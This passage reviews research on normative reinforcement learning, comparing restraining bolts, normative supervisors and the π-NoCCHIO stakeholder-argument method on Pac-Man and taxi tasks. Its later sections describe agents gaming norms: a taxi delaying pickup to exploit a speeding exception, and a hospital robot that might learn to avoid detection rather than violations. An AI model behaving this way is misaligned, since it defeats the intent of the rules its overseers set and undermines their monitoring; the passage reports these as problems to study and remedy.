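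Under the vegan norm, Pac-Man averaged 0.19 violations per game with policy fixes, 0.06 with OFTEN-DEEPRL, and 0.005 to 0.009 with restraining bolts. When Pac-Man was permitted to eat the blue ghost, the gap almost disappeared. The averages were 0.05 with policy fixes, 0.03 with OFTEN-DEEPRL, and 0.02 (PPO) and 0.05 (DQN) with bolts. Bolts seem the better choice if a good simulator is available and training takes few resources, while planning seems better if the designer already has a reliable model.

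### Learning from a panel of judges

All these methods start from a fixed list of norms and exceptions. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) presents π-NoCCHIO, a system in which several stakeholders argue about whether a norm applies. A software "avatar" represents each stakeholder by a set of arguments.

Suppose a self-driving taxi stops on the road, which is normally forbidden. The taxi company's avatar argues that taxis may stop to pick up passengers. The police avatar replies that there is a parking space nearby. This defeats the company's argument, so the norm applies and the taxi has violated it. If two arguments attack each other and nothing else settles the matter, a ranking of the stakeholders decides which argument wins. The taxi needs the avatars only during training, so a company can keep its arguments private afterwards, and investigators can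 reconnect the avatars after an accident.

The taxi learns one value for expected reward and another for expected violations, and picks the action with the highest expected reward among those with the fewest expected violations. Alcaraz objects to subtracting a penalty from the reward instead because, if rewards have no upper limit, some reward may be large enough to make a violation worthwhile. This is a good reason to keep the two values separate when nobody knows how large the rewards might get. In a game with known limits on rewards, a large enough penalty has the same effect.

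Keeping violations separate brings back the parked car, however, since the taxi will give up any reward to avoid the slightest risk of a violation. Alcaraz therefore offers a version with a margin of tolerance. Suppose three actions have these expected values:

| Action | Expected violations | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | 1 | 20 |
| c | 0.2 | 15 |

The strict taxi chooses a. A taxi with a margin of 0.3 considers both a and c and chooses c. The margin applies to each decision separately, so small risks can add up over a long journey.

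In a test on a ten-by-ten grid, the strict taxi committed no violations and earned 77 of the 79 points possible without a violation. On another map, a taxi with a margin of 1 cut across a stretch of pavement, accepting one violation for a higher reward.

### Agents that look for exceptions

In one taxi test, speeding was forbidden except for a taxi running late with a passenger in the evening. When Alcaraz removed the penalty for waiting, the taxi unexpectedly learned to delay collecting its passenger until evening so that it could speed. It committed no violation, but this was clearly not the purpose of the exception.

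Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance, and compares it to people adopting dogs during COVID-19 lockdowns so that they would be allowed outside. The normative supervisor produced something similar in 2022. Under one set of norms, Pac-Man could eat freely once it had broken the vegan norm. In 1,000 games it broke the norm 55 times and ate 97 ghosts, compared with 43 ghosts under the plain vegan norm. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that the extra points led Pac-Man into situations where it could not avoid eating a ghost.

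The proposed remedy is for the agent to learn who caused the exception. An agent is responsible for switching off a norm if another action would have made this less likely. The agent then chooses actions in this order:

1. fewest violations
2. fewest departures from norms that it switched off itself
3. highest reward

Suppose a care robot may cross a quiet ward only if its battery is nearly flat. Crossing counts against the robot if it ran the battery down on purpose, but not if the battery is low because of a faulty charger. A more lenient version also excuses an agent that had a legitimate goal it could not reach without triggering the exception. This approach seems better than trying to write exceptions that no agent could exploit, although the designer has to list the legitimate goals in advance.

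### From games to wards

Restraining bolts need a reliable way to label each state with the facts that the norms mention. In Pac-Man, the game program records when Pac-Man has eaten a ghost. On a hospital ward, a robot would have to work out from cameras and microphones whether a patient has refused a pill. Neufeld and colleagues point out that wrong labels lead to undeserved or missing penalties, which slow learning and make the policy worse. The robot might also learn to avoid detection instead of violations, for example by offering pills where the microphone works badly.

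The experiments are also small, with at most three norms at a time in a maze or on a grid. Training a single Pac-Man policy for 20 million steps took about five hours. During training, an agent learns the penalty for a violation by committing it. This is harmless in a game but unacceptable with patients, so a hospital would need a simulator accurate enough for what the agent learns there to carry over to real care.

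Even after successful training, a penalty discourages violations but doesn't rule them out. When the vegan norm was the only one imposed, Pac-Man still ate about one ghost in every 112 games with DQN and one in every 208 with PPO. A filter can block some of these violations. Neufeld and colleagues suggest combining their supervisor with other methods, for example as a last-minute check on an agent that already has an ethical planner. On the ward, a restraining bolt could teach the robot to set off for the bedside by 11:10, while the supervisor stopped it from taking the lift during a fire alarm, however highly the learned policy rated that action.
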